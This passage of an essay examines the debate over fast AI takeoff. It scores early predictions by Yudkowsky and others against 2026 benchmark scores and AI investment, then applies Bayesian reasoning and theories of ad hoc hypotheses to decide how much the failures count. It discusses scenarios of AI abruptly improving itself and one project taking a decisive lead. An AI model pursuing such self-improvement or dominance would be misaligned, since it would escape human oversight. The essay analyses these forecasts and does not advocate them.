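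Hanson, who put more weight on knowledge than on design, compared minds to cities. New York has many design flaws, but a better-planned city in the desert would attract few people, because New York's value comes from everything already in it. He argued that machines would likewise have to acquire the vast knowledge in people's heads.

Tests of current models show how much computing power matters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Users can set how much work a model does on each task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, which cost $10.04. Running the same model for longer raised its score by 23 points, far more than the gap between the best models of rival companies.

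Better methods have mattered too. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 per cent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Lower prices explain some of that saving, and better design probably explains some too. Yudkowsky's guess of ten insights may turn out to be about right, since there is no agreed way to count them. But he was wrong to expect that the right insights would let a team manage with modest hardware.

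### Investment and economic growth

If a small team can build advanced AI in a basement, nobody has to spend a fortune on it first. The 2011 debate implied this, although no one said it. Yudkowsky did tell the audience that AI could arrive without technological progress speeding up, and that any progress at all would eventually be enough.

In 2021 he was more explicit about economic growth, and expected world GDP "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". He reasoned that GDP tends to return to its trend even when part of the economy changes suddenly, but he thought that an AI able to build advanced nanotechnology could push it off trend for good. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy earlier. He thought that very powerful AI would arrive some years before incredibly powerful AI, and that the former might make the economy grow by, say, 50 per cent a year.

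Companies have spent enormous sums on AI before it can do AI research by itself. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, gives third-quarter figures for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its capital spending was $51.355 billion, or about $560 million a day. Its free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was minus $9.065 billion, negative for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet does not spend all of this on AI, but even a small part of it would fund many projects small enough to run in a basement.

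The GDP prediction is harder to score. At Alphabet's third-quarter rate, a year's capital spending is about $205 billion, or only around 0.2 per cent of world output, so a company can spend this much without noticeably changing the trend in world GDP. In 2025 defenders of fast takeoff could still point out that AI had had no discernible effect on world GDP. Nor has anyone seen the 50 per cent growth that Christiano expected to come first. Under the early theory, the surprising fact is the investment itself, because it means that many people with a lot of money saw powerful AI coming and had years to prepare.

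### From "village idiot" to "Einstein"

Yudkowsky's 2008 diagram placed a village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a line of intelligence that also included animals, whereas people often picture the two at opposite ends. The diagram suggests that an AI would spend a long time below human level and then pass through the whole human range very quickly.

Yudkowsky's 2011 argument about evolution helps explain why he put them so close together. Suppose a complicated piece of brain machinery needs ten genes, and half the population has each gene. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, because 0.5^10 is about 0.001. Evolution can hardly build such machinery until nearly everyone has the genes it needs. Yudkowsky concluded that everyone has the same mental machinery, apart from people with brain damage or genetic defects.

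The conclusion about machinery may well be right, but it does not show that people perform at nearly the same level. People with very similar brains differ enormously in how well they play chess or do mathematics. If the range of human performance is wide, an AI can take a long time to cross it.

In 2025 a social media user wrote that recent years had proved the diagram completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had "underestimated this distance", and partly blamed "youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that the step had taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, and that he had won a bet against people who expected slower progress.

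The admission led to an argument about what the diagram had meant. One critic called it the most obvious example of Yudkowsky being wrong about AI. Adam Scholl replied that the original essay argued that the differences between people tell us little about how much more intelligent a mind could be in principle, and that it could be right about that however long the step took. The critic accepted this and apologized for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told the critic that there was nothing to take back. He confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and said that the vastness of the space above Einstein was a separate matter.

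Scholl's reply therefore defends the essay's claim about the range of possible minds, but Yudkowsky's admission about time still stands. The admission also fits how others understood the theory. The writer Scott Alexander, explaining the worry of Bostrom and others, described a hard takeoff as an AI going from being as smart as a cow on 1 January to building a ring around the Sun by 1 February.

It is difficult to say exactly how long the step has taken, because models have been far better than most people at some tasks while failing at others that almost anyone can do. Even counting from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, AI had spent two and a half years on the step by late 2026. That is very fast compared with the decades before it, as some defenders say, but years give people time to notice what is happening and respond, and the early warnings about fast takeoff assumed that people would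 have almost no time.

### How close the leading developers are

Yudkowsky's prediction of a decisive lead was mainly about takeoff itself. In 2011 Hanson asked why one basement project should get so far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky answered that this became much more plausible if an AI could produce new knowledge millions of times faster than people. No AI was doing that in 2011, so his answer alone does not imply that one company would be far ahead in 2026.

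His description of AI projects in the same debate does suggest an uneven race before takeoff. He compared them to species, which share genes among their own members but not with other species. Projects of the time mostly wrote their own code and used little that other projects had learned. If that had continued, one good idea could have put a project well ahead for years.

Artificial Analysis's index shows a close race instead. These are the scores of each company's best model:

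| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | about 62 | 61 |

Anthropic led when Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its index on 27 October. Google took first place the next day with a model that only selected users could try (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November Anthropic was back in first place with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). Google's next model came out a day later and ranked third (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

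The lead also changed earlier in the year. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* put OpenAI first in January with 50 points, ahead of Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google was four points ahead of Anthropic in February. Huxiu describes a three-way tie in April, and by July Anthropic had the top model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. First place passed from one sole leader to another at least four times in 2026.

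Scores from different months are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps making the tests harder. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 in February but only 30 on the version in use in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on that later version, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) described Google's new flagship model as nowhere to be seen. Eight weeks later, Google was in first place. It is unclear from the scores whether Google copied its rivals or had the same ideas independently, but either way the companies ahead of it could not keep their lead.

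Which company leads also depends on the test. On 27 October, five companies each had a model that led at least one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index. A month later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Claude Fable 5.2, which gives Anthropic its lead on the overall index, costs $26.54 per task at its highest setting, about four times as much as Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

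Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. On 27 October the best of these was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points, 12 behind the leader, though its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, which put them 26 points behind the leader and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model. Artificial Analysis measured the lag in points, which do not convert into months. The size of the lag also depends heavily on the tests, since the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model had been only 3 points on the previous version of the index.

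The lag gives some support to the idea that rivals cannot copy a leader's methods immediately. It does not support the idea that one project will be alone in front, because three companies have stayed close together. However, the index covers only models that companies let outsiders test, and any of these companies may have a stronger model that it has not released. A small difference in points could also matter a great deal if it meant that one company's AI could do AI research before the others.

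### What the early writers got right

Critics picked these five predictions after seeing the results, so the list leaves out successes. The most important success is that Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom took human-level AI seriously when most experts did not. Hanson shares some of the credit, since in 2011 he expected machines to take over much of society's thinking within a century.

Yudkowsky was also right that AI would not need a separate theory for every subject. A single model can now write code, answer questions about physics and do office work, which is why Artificial Analysis can give it one score for all of them. Even his remarks to Hanson about the basement AI included a sound guess, that it could take whatever interested it from the internet. Modern models learn from huge amounts of online text, although they need far more computing power than he expected. Good's guess that the first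 ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry also looks better now than it did for most of the twentieth century.

They also identified a goal that AI companies later pursued, which was to build AI that can improve itself. Fortune reported that by April 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had told employees that better coding models were a step towards it.

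## Deciding which premise a failure counts against

Several of Yudkowsky's early predictions failed, and Duhem would have relied on good sense to decide which premise was at fault. Since the late 1970s, some philosophers have tried to improve on this by using probability theory to work out how much confidence a reasonable person should lose in each premise after a failure.

Their approach takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. A person starts with a prior probability for a hypothesis *H*, which is their confidence in it before they see the evidence. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 0.9 becomes odds of 9 to 1:

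new odds on *H* = old odds on *H* × (probability of the evidence if *H* is true ÷ probability of the evidence if *H* is false)

A surprising result therefore counts against a hypothesis only if it would have been less surprising had the hypothesis been false.

### Why astronomers did not blame Newton for the Moon

Jon Dorling, a philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, published the best-known calculation of this kind in 1979 and refined it in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). It concerns the Moon, which astronomers had noticed seemed to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory would produce this effect, and his colleagues saw this as a triumph for Newton. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The same observations now contradicted the theory, but astronomers treated them as a minor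 embarrassment.

This looks like a double standard, but Dorling argues that it was rational. Let *H* be Newton's theory, and let *A* be the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing disturbs the Earth's rotation enough to matter. (If the tides slow the Earth down, days get longer, and the Moon covers more of its orbit in each one.) He guessed that a typical astronomer gave *H* a probability of 0.9 and *A* a probability of 0.6. If *A* is false, some unknown disturbance is at work, and the observation is about equally likely whichever theory of gravity is true. If *A* is true, Newton's theory rules the observation out, but so do nearly all its rivals. Dorling put the share of rivals that could explain it at about 2 per cent, weighted by how seriously astronomers took them. Since the odds on *A* are 1.5, the result is:

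new odds on *H* = 9 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 8.74

The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability of *A* falls from 0.6 to 0.003. The astronomers were also right, because the tides do slow the Earth.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, whose textbook made the method popular, got a similar result for Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.83. Howson and Urbach again started with a probability of 0.9 for the hypothesis and 0.6 for the assumption that the measurements were accurate and the samples pure. They calculated that the chlorine result should lower the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.88, but that of the assumption to 0.07.

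Dorling says that whether rival theories predicted the awkward result matters more than which premise was less probable, so a failure does not always count most against the less probable premise. The table shows why. Its middle column gives his own results, and the last column follows from his formulas.

| Starting probabilities | If 2 per cent of rivals predicted the result | If all rivals predicted it |
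|---|---|---|
| Theory 0.9, auxiliary 0.6 | Theory 0.90, auxiliary 0.003 | Theory 0.78, auxiliary 0.13 |
| Theory 0.6, auxiliary 0.9 | Theory 0.56, auxiliary 0.07 | Theory 0.13, auxiliary 0.78 |

When rival theories predicted the result, the failure counts more against the less probable premise. When they did not, it counts against the auxiliary premise, even if that premise started out as the more probable of the two.

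Dorling contrasts the Moon case with Marx's prediction that workers would get poorer under capitalism. Almost every rival theory implied that living standards would rise, so when they did, Marx's theory became much less probable. Fast takeoff is closer to Marx's position than to Newton's, because gradualists expected heavy investment and a close race between developers before takeoff. Newton's theory also had its probability of 0.9 because of more than a century of successful predictions, while no one has yet tested the central claim of fast takeoff.

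Sometimes a wrong prediction supports the theory behind it. Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas tested the idea that tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism, and their prediction of the effect's size was off by a factor of two. Dorling points out that physicists still took the experiment as strong support, because without such currents there was no reason to expect any such effect. Yudkowsky's wrong prediction about how long AI would take to go from "village idiot" to "Einstein" may be a similar case. People who expected many decades were further off, so the result supports him against them. It supports him much less against Christiano, who said in 2023 that he was not sure he and Yudkowsky had meaningfully different timelines.

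### A worked example

The same method shows what the close race between AI companies does to the middle core. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

- *H* is the claim that AI research by AI speeds itself up abruptly. Its prior is 0.5.
- *A* is the claim that one project is far ahead before takeoff begins. Its prior is 0.6.
- *E* is the observation that the leading rivals are close. It has a probability of 0.05 if *A* is true, since a company might be hiding a much stronger model, and 0.6 if *A* is false, since the leader might still have a moderate lead.

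*A* and *E* are both true with probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. *A* is false and *E* is true with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. After seeing *E*, the probability of *A* is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.27, or about 0.11.

What happens to *H* depends on how much more likely *A* is if *H* is true.

| Connection between *A* and *H* | Probability of *A* if *H* is true | Probability of *A* if *H* is false | *A* after seeing *E* | *H* after seeing *E* |
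|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Loose | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Strict: *H* implies *A* | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

With the loose connection, for example, *E* has a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.16 if *H* is true, and 0.38 if *H* is false. Since *H* started at 0.5, its new probability is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.38), or about 0.30.

A defender and a critic could therefore agree that *A* has failed, and agree on every number in the list, but still disagree about fast takeoff because they disagree about how closely the early authors connected *A* to *H*. Good did not connect them, so the top row fits him. Yudkowsky is harder to place. In 2011 he explained to Hanson why one project would get so far ahead, but his explanation applied only once takeoff had begun, which suggests no connection. However, he also thought that AI mainly lacked a few deep insights.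 If he was right, takeoff would probably be abrupt, and a team that found one of those insights early could be well ahead before takeoff started. Because this belief supports both claims, it makes each evidence for the other, so the middle row seems fairest to him.

A defender could still coherently insist on the top row by saying that the race before takeoff has nothing to do with insights. The defender would then need either another reason to expect an abrupt takeoff or an explanation of why deep insights would make takeoff abrupt without making the earlier race uneven.

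### Predictions that need both premises

In this example, the close race counts against *A* directly and against *H* only through *A*. Many predictions need both premises. Michael Strevens proposed a formula for such cases in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001). It gives the new probability of *H* for someone who has learned only that *H* and *A* are not both true:

new P(*H*) = P(*H*) × (1 − P(*A* if *H*)) ÷ (1 − P(*A* if *H*) × P(*H*))

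If *H* has a prior of 0.5, *A* has a prior of 0.6, and the two are independent, the failed prediction lowers *H* to 0.29 and *A* to 0.43. A defender of fast takeoff therefore cannot protect *H* just by showing that it is independent of *A*. The defender must also show that the failed prediction follows from *A* alone.

Strevens wanted a new formula because he thought the standard solution begged the question against people who say that Duhem's problem has no solution. In the case of the Moon, for instance, whoever supplies the figure of 2 per cent has already done much to decide which premise will be blamed.

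Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Evidence seldom shows only that two premises are not both true. The close race, for example, also makes *A* unlikely even if *H* is false. Someone who applied Strevens's formula to it would give *A* a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.11, and would blame *H* for a failure that might have nothing to do with *H*.

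In *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), Darrell Rowbottom argues that scientists can grade auxiliary hypotheses without using priors, by how well they have stood up to tests of their own, and that this deals with Duhem's problem as well as the Bayesian method does. It would have worked for Uranus, because astronomers could test the old observations separately from the theory of gravity. It helps less with fast takeoff, because in 2008 neither the assumption that a desktop computer could run a human-level mind nor the claim that AI would improve itself abruptly had passed a serious test.

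### How much the investment should change people's minds

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is one of the few people who have put a number on any of this. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who still expects a sudden takeoff, complained that most of his colleagues thought the idea somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified. Greenblatt answered that there was evidence against it, but that it had not been falsified. He argued that the sudden-takeoff view made almost no prediction about investment in earlier AI systems, whereas the slower view predicted a great deal of it. Because massive investment had followed, he thought people should update towards slower takeoff by about 2 to 1.

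An update of that size halves the odds on fast takeoff. Someone who started at 0.5 would drop to 0.33, and someone who started at 0.9 to 0.82. The second person still thinks fast takeoff is very likely and has made no error in reasoning, as Greenblatt acknowledged.

Greenblatt gave about a 3 per cent chance to an extreme scenario in which a small team with little computing power goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. Undoing a 2-to-1 update would raise that only to about 6 per cent. His doubts came mostly from the general observation that inventors tend to build a poor version of a technology before a good one, and from his view that computing power drives progress.

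### Christiano asks where the theory would give ground

Christiano had wanted Yudkowsky to commit to forecasts for years. In 2021 he offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, because he thought a real disagreement about takeoff should produce different forecasts about something sooner. Yudkowsky replied that his story looked like "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", so both of them would predict the next few years by extending current trends. He suggested that Christiano publish a five-year forecast and take credit if it came true. Christiano objected that his forecasts would show little without Yudkowsky's probabilities to compare them with. He was right under Bayes' rule, because the update depends on how likely each side thought the result was.

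In discussing Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) also disagreed about what it means for AI to have an early impact. Christiano had described slow takeoff as the view on which AI matters sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually put AI's large effects further from the present. Christiano meant sooner relative to the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

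In 2023 Christiano put his demand in dollar terms. On the slow view, AI would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. On the fast view it would earn less, which he took to mean anywhere from $10 million, for ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion. That range covers six powers of ten. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to begin in each, then reaching $1 billion without one rules out two of the six. This outcome had a probability of only two-thirds on the fast view but was nearly certain on the slow view, so it favours slow takeoff by 3 to 2. The table continues his calculation.

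| Yearly revenue from AI, with no takeoff yet | Update towards slow takeoff | Fast takeoff, if it started at 0.5 | Fast takeoff, if it started at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| $100 billion | 3 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $1 trillion | 6 to 1 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

Christiano thought spending might be a better measure than revenue. By that measure, the industry has very probably passed the amount in the second row. Alphabet's yearly capital spending alone is about twice that amount, though not all of it goes to AI.

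Christiano complained that supporters of fast takeoff, and Yudkowsky in particular, would not admit that such evidence counted against them. He said he did not know where someone with their view "would give ground". Byrnes rejected the calculation. He said fast takeoff has no more to do with today's AI revenue than the conservation of energy has to do with the half-life of tritium, and that Christiano had no right to invent a prediction for it. He thought present models were not even early versions of the AI that would take off. Christiano answered that if present models transformed the world first, the later takeoff would no longer be sudden in the sense that mattered. He concluded that Byrnes had to believe their impact would level off somewhere, and asked him where.

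Christiano has the stronger argument, though his numbers overstate it. A theory that says the world will look fairly ordinary until takeoff does limit how much AI can change the world beforehand. But Byrnes gave a good reason to raise the low end of the range. The translation industry was said to be worth $60 billion a year, and computers had been doing some of that work badly since the 1990s, so it was reasonable to expect ordinary AI to earn at least $1 billion. Since both sides would have expected that much, reaching $1 billion is not evidence for either. If the range starts there instead of at $10 million, reaching $100 billion favours slow takeoff by 2 to 1 rather than 3 to 1.

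Yudkowsky did not give a dollar figure in 2021, but he accepted that huge increases in GDP before the end would be a sign that Christiano was right. Another participant in the 2023 discussion defended him by separating weak thinking, which can earn money, from strong thinking, which can keep improving itself. On this account, Yudkowsky had become less sure how much weak thinking could earn but had no new reason to doubt the division, and an update by a factor of two to four was too small to change which view he favoured. Christiano replied that nobody should keep ignoring such updates, because ten updates of 2 to 1 are enough to reduce someone's confidence from 99.9 per cent to 50.

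### How to protect a theory with probabilities

Christiano's point about adding up small updates is correct only if each one brings new information. Some of Yudkowsky's five failed predictions failed for the same reason. Once AI turned out to need enormous computing power, it was no surprise that large companies built it or that they spent heavily. Counting these failures separately counts much of the same evidence several times. A critic who made a 2-to-1 update for each of the five would get 32 to 1 and go from 0.9 to 0.22, which is too large a drop.

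Defenders can abuse the method too, even with correct arithmetic. The probabilities are personal judgements, so someone who knows the outcome can choose them to get the answer they want. They can give *H* an initial probability of 0.99, or declare that *A* never had any connection to *H*. They can also be vague about the alternatives, because "*H* is false" covers theories that no one has thought of yet, and nobody knows how likely a close race was under those theories.

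Dorling recognized this danger and asked readers to try their own numbers. A result is trustworthy only if it holds under any reasonable change in the inputs. His verdict on the Moon does, because the auxiliary loses far more probability than Newton's theory across a wide range of priors. In the worked example, *A* ends at 0.11 in every row, so the claim that one project would be far ahead beforehand is very doubtful whatever one thinks about takeoff. But *H* ends anywhere from 0.09 to 0.50, depending on how likely a close race is taken to be with and without an abrupt takeoff to follow. Its early supporters never stated these probabilities precisely, though they could have settled the matter by writing them down in 2008.

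## Testing whether an added condition is ad hoc

After supporters decide which premise to blame for a failed prediction, they still have to repair the theory. Supporters of fast takeoff often do this by adding a condition, so that "AI will improve itself abruptly" becomes "AI will improve itself abruptly once such-and-such is true". An added condition always makes a theory harder to refute, because the theory then rules out less. "If *P*, then *Q*" is false whenever *P* happens without *Q*, but "if *P* and *R*, then *Q*" is false only when *P* and *R* both happen without *Q*.

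That is a reason for suspicion, but good laws have conditions too. Water boils at 100 °C only at sea-level pressure, and nobody thinks physicists are cheating when they add this condition. They can also say at what temperature water boils on a mountain. Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* gives an example of a bad condition. Someone who believes that all bread is nourishing learns that the bread from one region of France is poisonous, and now believes that all bread is nourishing except the bread from that region. The new belief fits all the facts, but it is clearly suspect.

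### Popper's demand for independent tests

Popper called a hypothesis ad hoc if someone introduces it to deal with a particular difficulty and nobody can test it in any other way. The French exception comes close to this, because it only restates that the bread was bad. If people instead attributed the illness to a fungus growing on the region's grain, they could look for the fungus elsewhere and predict which other loaves would make people ill.

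The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reports two reasons Popper gave for distrusting ad hoc hypotheses. One was that such a hypothesis is circular, because the only evidence for it is the fact it explains. This argument is weak, since a doctor who infers measles from a rash and then explains the rash by the measles is not reasoning in a circle. Popper's better reason was that science should aim for theories that rule out more, and an ad hoc hypothesis does not help with that.

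Popper's own example of an untestable rescue came from physics, and it turned out to be testable. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled. They split a beam of light and sent the two halves along arms at right angles, to mirrors and back. If each arm has length *L*, light travels at speed *c*, and the apparatus moves through the ether at speed *v*, the round trips should take:

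along the direction of motion: 2*L* ÷ [*c*(1 − *v*²/*c*²)]

across it: 2*L* ÷ [*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)]

The trip along the direction of motion takes slightly longer, so turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern the beams made when they met again. Michelson and Morley found nothing like the shift they expected. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which makes the two times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, this would shorten the planet by about six centimetres. A ruler could not measure the contraction, because the ruler would shrink as well.

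In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that physicists could test the contraction by making the arms unequal. If their lengths are *L*₁ and *L*₂, and the contraction is real, the two times differ by:

2(*L*₁ − *L*₂) ÷ [*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)]

This depends on *v*, which should change as the Earth turns and goes round the Sun, so the pattern should drift over the day and the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had already done this experiment and reported no such drift in 1932. The contraction hypothesis was therefore testable and, without Lorentz's later idea that moving clocks also run slow, false. Popper accepted the correction, but replied that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's theory and that being ad hoc is a matter of degree. The episode shows critics that a condition may look untestable only because nobody has thought of the right test.

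### Empty, unconfirmed and arbitrary revisions

Lakatos thought Popper's test was necessary but too permissive. He and his student Elie Zahar distinguished three ways a revision can be ad hoc.

A revision can be empty, meaning it has no testable consequences beyond those of the earlier theory. Lakatos's example, in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, is Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles. In Lakatos's view, it ruled out nothing beyond what the theories Galileo wanted to improve on had already ruled out. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who had suggested the example to Lakatos, thought it showed that an ad hoc theory can be valuable.

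A revision can also have new consequences that nobody has confirmed. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that when light interacts with matter, energy is conserved only on average, not in every event. The proposal was bold and had clear consequences, and experiments refuted it within about a year. Zahar's definition also covers predictions that nobody has tested yet. Distinguishing these from refuted predictions is useful, because a prediction about AI in 2030 has not failed if it is merely untested in 2026.

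Finally, a revision can be arbitrary, in that nothing in the programme's own ideas suggests it. Many eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. Some substances gain weight when they burn, so a few chemists, including Friedrich Gren, proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. Barnes reports that even some supporters of the theory found this unconvincing. Nothing else chemists knew of had negative weight, and many things do get lighter when they burn.

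The rule against arbitrary revisions stops a theory from getting credit for an unrelated prediction. Suppose a supporter of fast takeoff adds a geologist's surprising earthquake forecast to the theory. If the earthquake happens, the enlarged theory has made a novel prediction that came true, but no one has learned anything about AI. The philosopher Marc Lange thinks Lorentz's theory had a similar flaw, because evidence for the contraction did not support the rest of his theory of electricity and light, and evidence for the rest did not support the contraction. Lange suggests that this is why Einstein called the contraction ad hoc. But Lorentz had a reason for the contraction, which Zahar used to defend him. If motion through the ether changes the forces that hold solids together in the same way as it changes electrical forces, solids should shrink by exactly the required amount.

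The contraction hypothesis therefore had testable content, but its prediction failed in 1932. People still disagree about whether it was arbitrary. Votsis argues in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within* that scientists have no single concept of ad hocness, and this example supports him. Calling a revision "ad hoc" is not much use unless the critic also explains in what way it is ad hoc.

### Lakatos's charge against the Marxists

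Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, a talk for BBC radio, discussed other failed Marxist predictions besides those about wages and the first socialist revolution. Marxists had predicted that socialist societies would have no revolutions and that there would be no conflicts of interest between socialist countries. The uprisings in East Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956, the Prague Spring of 1968, and the split between the Soviet Union and China contradicted these predictions. Marxists explained all of these events, but Lakatos said that their auxiliary hypotheses "were all cooked up after the event".

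Le Verrier also proposed Neptune only after Uranus had strayed from its predicted orbit. Worrall observes that this was ad hoc in the everyday sense but still added content, so the timing can't be the whole problem. The more serious part of Lakatos's charge is that the explanations led to no successful prediction.

We can check whether an added condition is ad hoc, and the Marxist theory of imperialism is a good first case. According to the theory, wages in rich countries rose because colonies paid for them. This arguably makes a new prediction, that wages will fall when the colonies become independent. Western European countries lost nearly all their colonies in the three decades after 1945, and wages there rose quickly. On this reading, the revision was not empty, but its new prediction failed. A Marxist could reply that rich countries went on exploiting their former colonies by other means.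 This might be true, but it is another explanation after the event, and it would have to be checked for new predictions too.

Lakatos thought people could honestly stick with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as they kept its record public. By that standard, a critic can show that a revision to a fast-takeoff theory is ad hoc without accusing its supporters of bad faith.

### What counts as a new prediction

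A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher shows why people care about predictions made in advance. One person watches 99 coin tosses, records the results, and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person writes down the same hundred results before any toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The lists and the evidence are identical, but most people would trust the second person's forecast of the last toss far more. The odds against guessing 99 tosses by luck are about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1, so that person probably has some method that works.

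It doesn't follow that a claim is weak whenever someone has built it to fit the data. Deborah Mayo, another philosopher, gives the example of working out the average test score of a class from a list of everyone's scores. The result fits the list because of how one calculated it, and the list is still excellent evidence for it. Philosophers have therefore tried to say more exactly what makes a prediction novel, and there are three main answers:

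- Temporal novelty: nobody knew the fact when the theorist proposed the theory.
- Use-novelty: the theorist did not use the fact to build the theory, whether or not people already knew it.
- Novelty against rivals: the best competing theory does not imply the fact.

Popper and, at first, Lakatos favoured temporal novelty, which is easy to check but has odd results. In 1819 the physicist Siméon Poisson showed that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light had an apparently absurd consequence, a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Two astronomers had seen such a spot a century earlier, but physicists had forgotten about it. Under temporal novelty, those sightings mean the spot was not a novel prediction, but it would be strange if rediscovering them weakened the case for Fresnel's theory.

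Zahar proposed use-novelty in 1973 to avoid this problem, using Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds of precession per century as his example. The anomaly was old, but Zahar argued that Einstein had not used it to construct general relativity. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, point out that use-novelty is harder to check than temporal novelty, and list Mercury among the cases that historians dispute. Einstein had told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit. Critics also object that the strength of the evidence should not depend on what a theorist was thinking.

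John Worrall asks whether theorists needed the fact to construct the theory. Many theories have a free parameter, a number that must be set from observations. For example, the wave theory does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can shine the light through two slits, measure the stripes on a screen, and calculate the wavelength from them. Because the stripes are used to set the wavelength, they don't support the idea that light is a wave. The bright spot does support it, because it follows from the idea without any such adjustment. General relativity likewise had no free parameter that Einstein could have adjusted to get 43 arcseconds, even if he hoped for that result.

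A takeoff threshold can be a free parameter too. A supporter might say that takeoff begins once AI does half of all AI research, change this to three-quarters when AI reaches half without takeoff, and later change it to nine-tenths. Each new threshold fits what has happened so far because the supporter chose it to fit, so the fit is no evidence for the theory.

In 1974, Alan Musgrave proposed comparing the theory with its rivals. The table shows how the three standards can lead to different judgments of the same fact.

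| Fact and theory | Unknown at the time | Not needed to build the theory | Not implied by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot, in Fresnel's theory | Yes, apart from the forgotten sightings | Yes | Yes |
| Planets sometimes appear to move backwards, in Copernicus's theory | No | Yes | No |
| Mercury's 43 arcseconds, in general relativity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mercury's 43 arcseconds, in Newton's theory with a flattened Sun | No | No | No |

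People had seen the planets appear to reverse direction since antiquity. Copernicus's theory implies that this happens whenever the Earth overtakes a planet or a planet overtakes the Earth. Ptolemy's older theory, which put the Earth at the centre, also implied it, but only because astronomers had added extra circles to the planets' paths and adjusted them to fit. The backward motion is therefore novel for Copernicus by Worrall's standard but not by Musgrave's.

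The last two rows concern the same fact about Mercury's orbit. A defender of Newton could suppose that the Sun bulges at its equator by just enough to produce the missing 43 arcseconds. General relativity predicts the orbit, whereas the adjusted Newtonian theory only accommodates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* mentions this comparison, which comes from Colin Howson.

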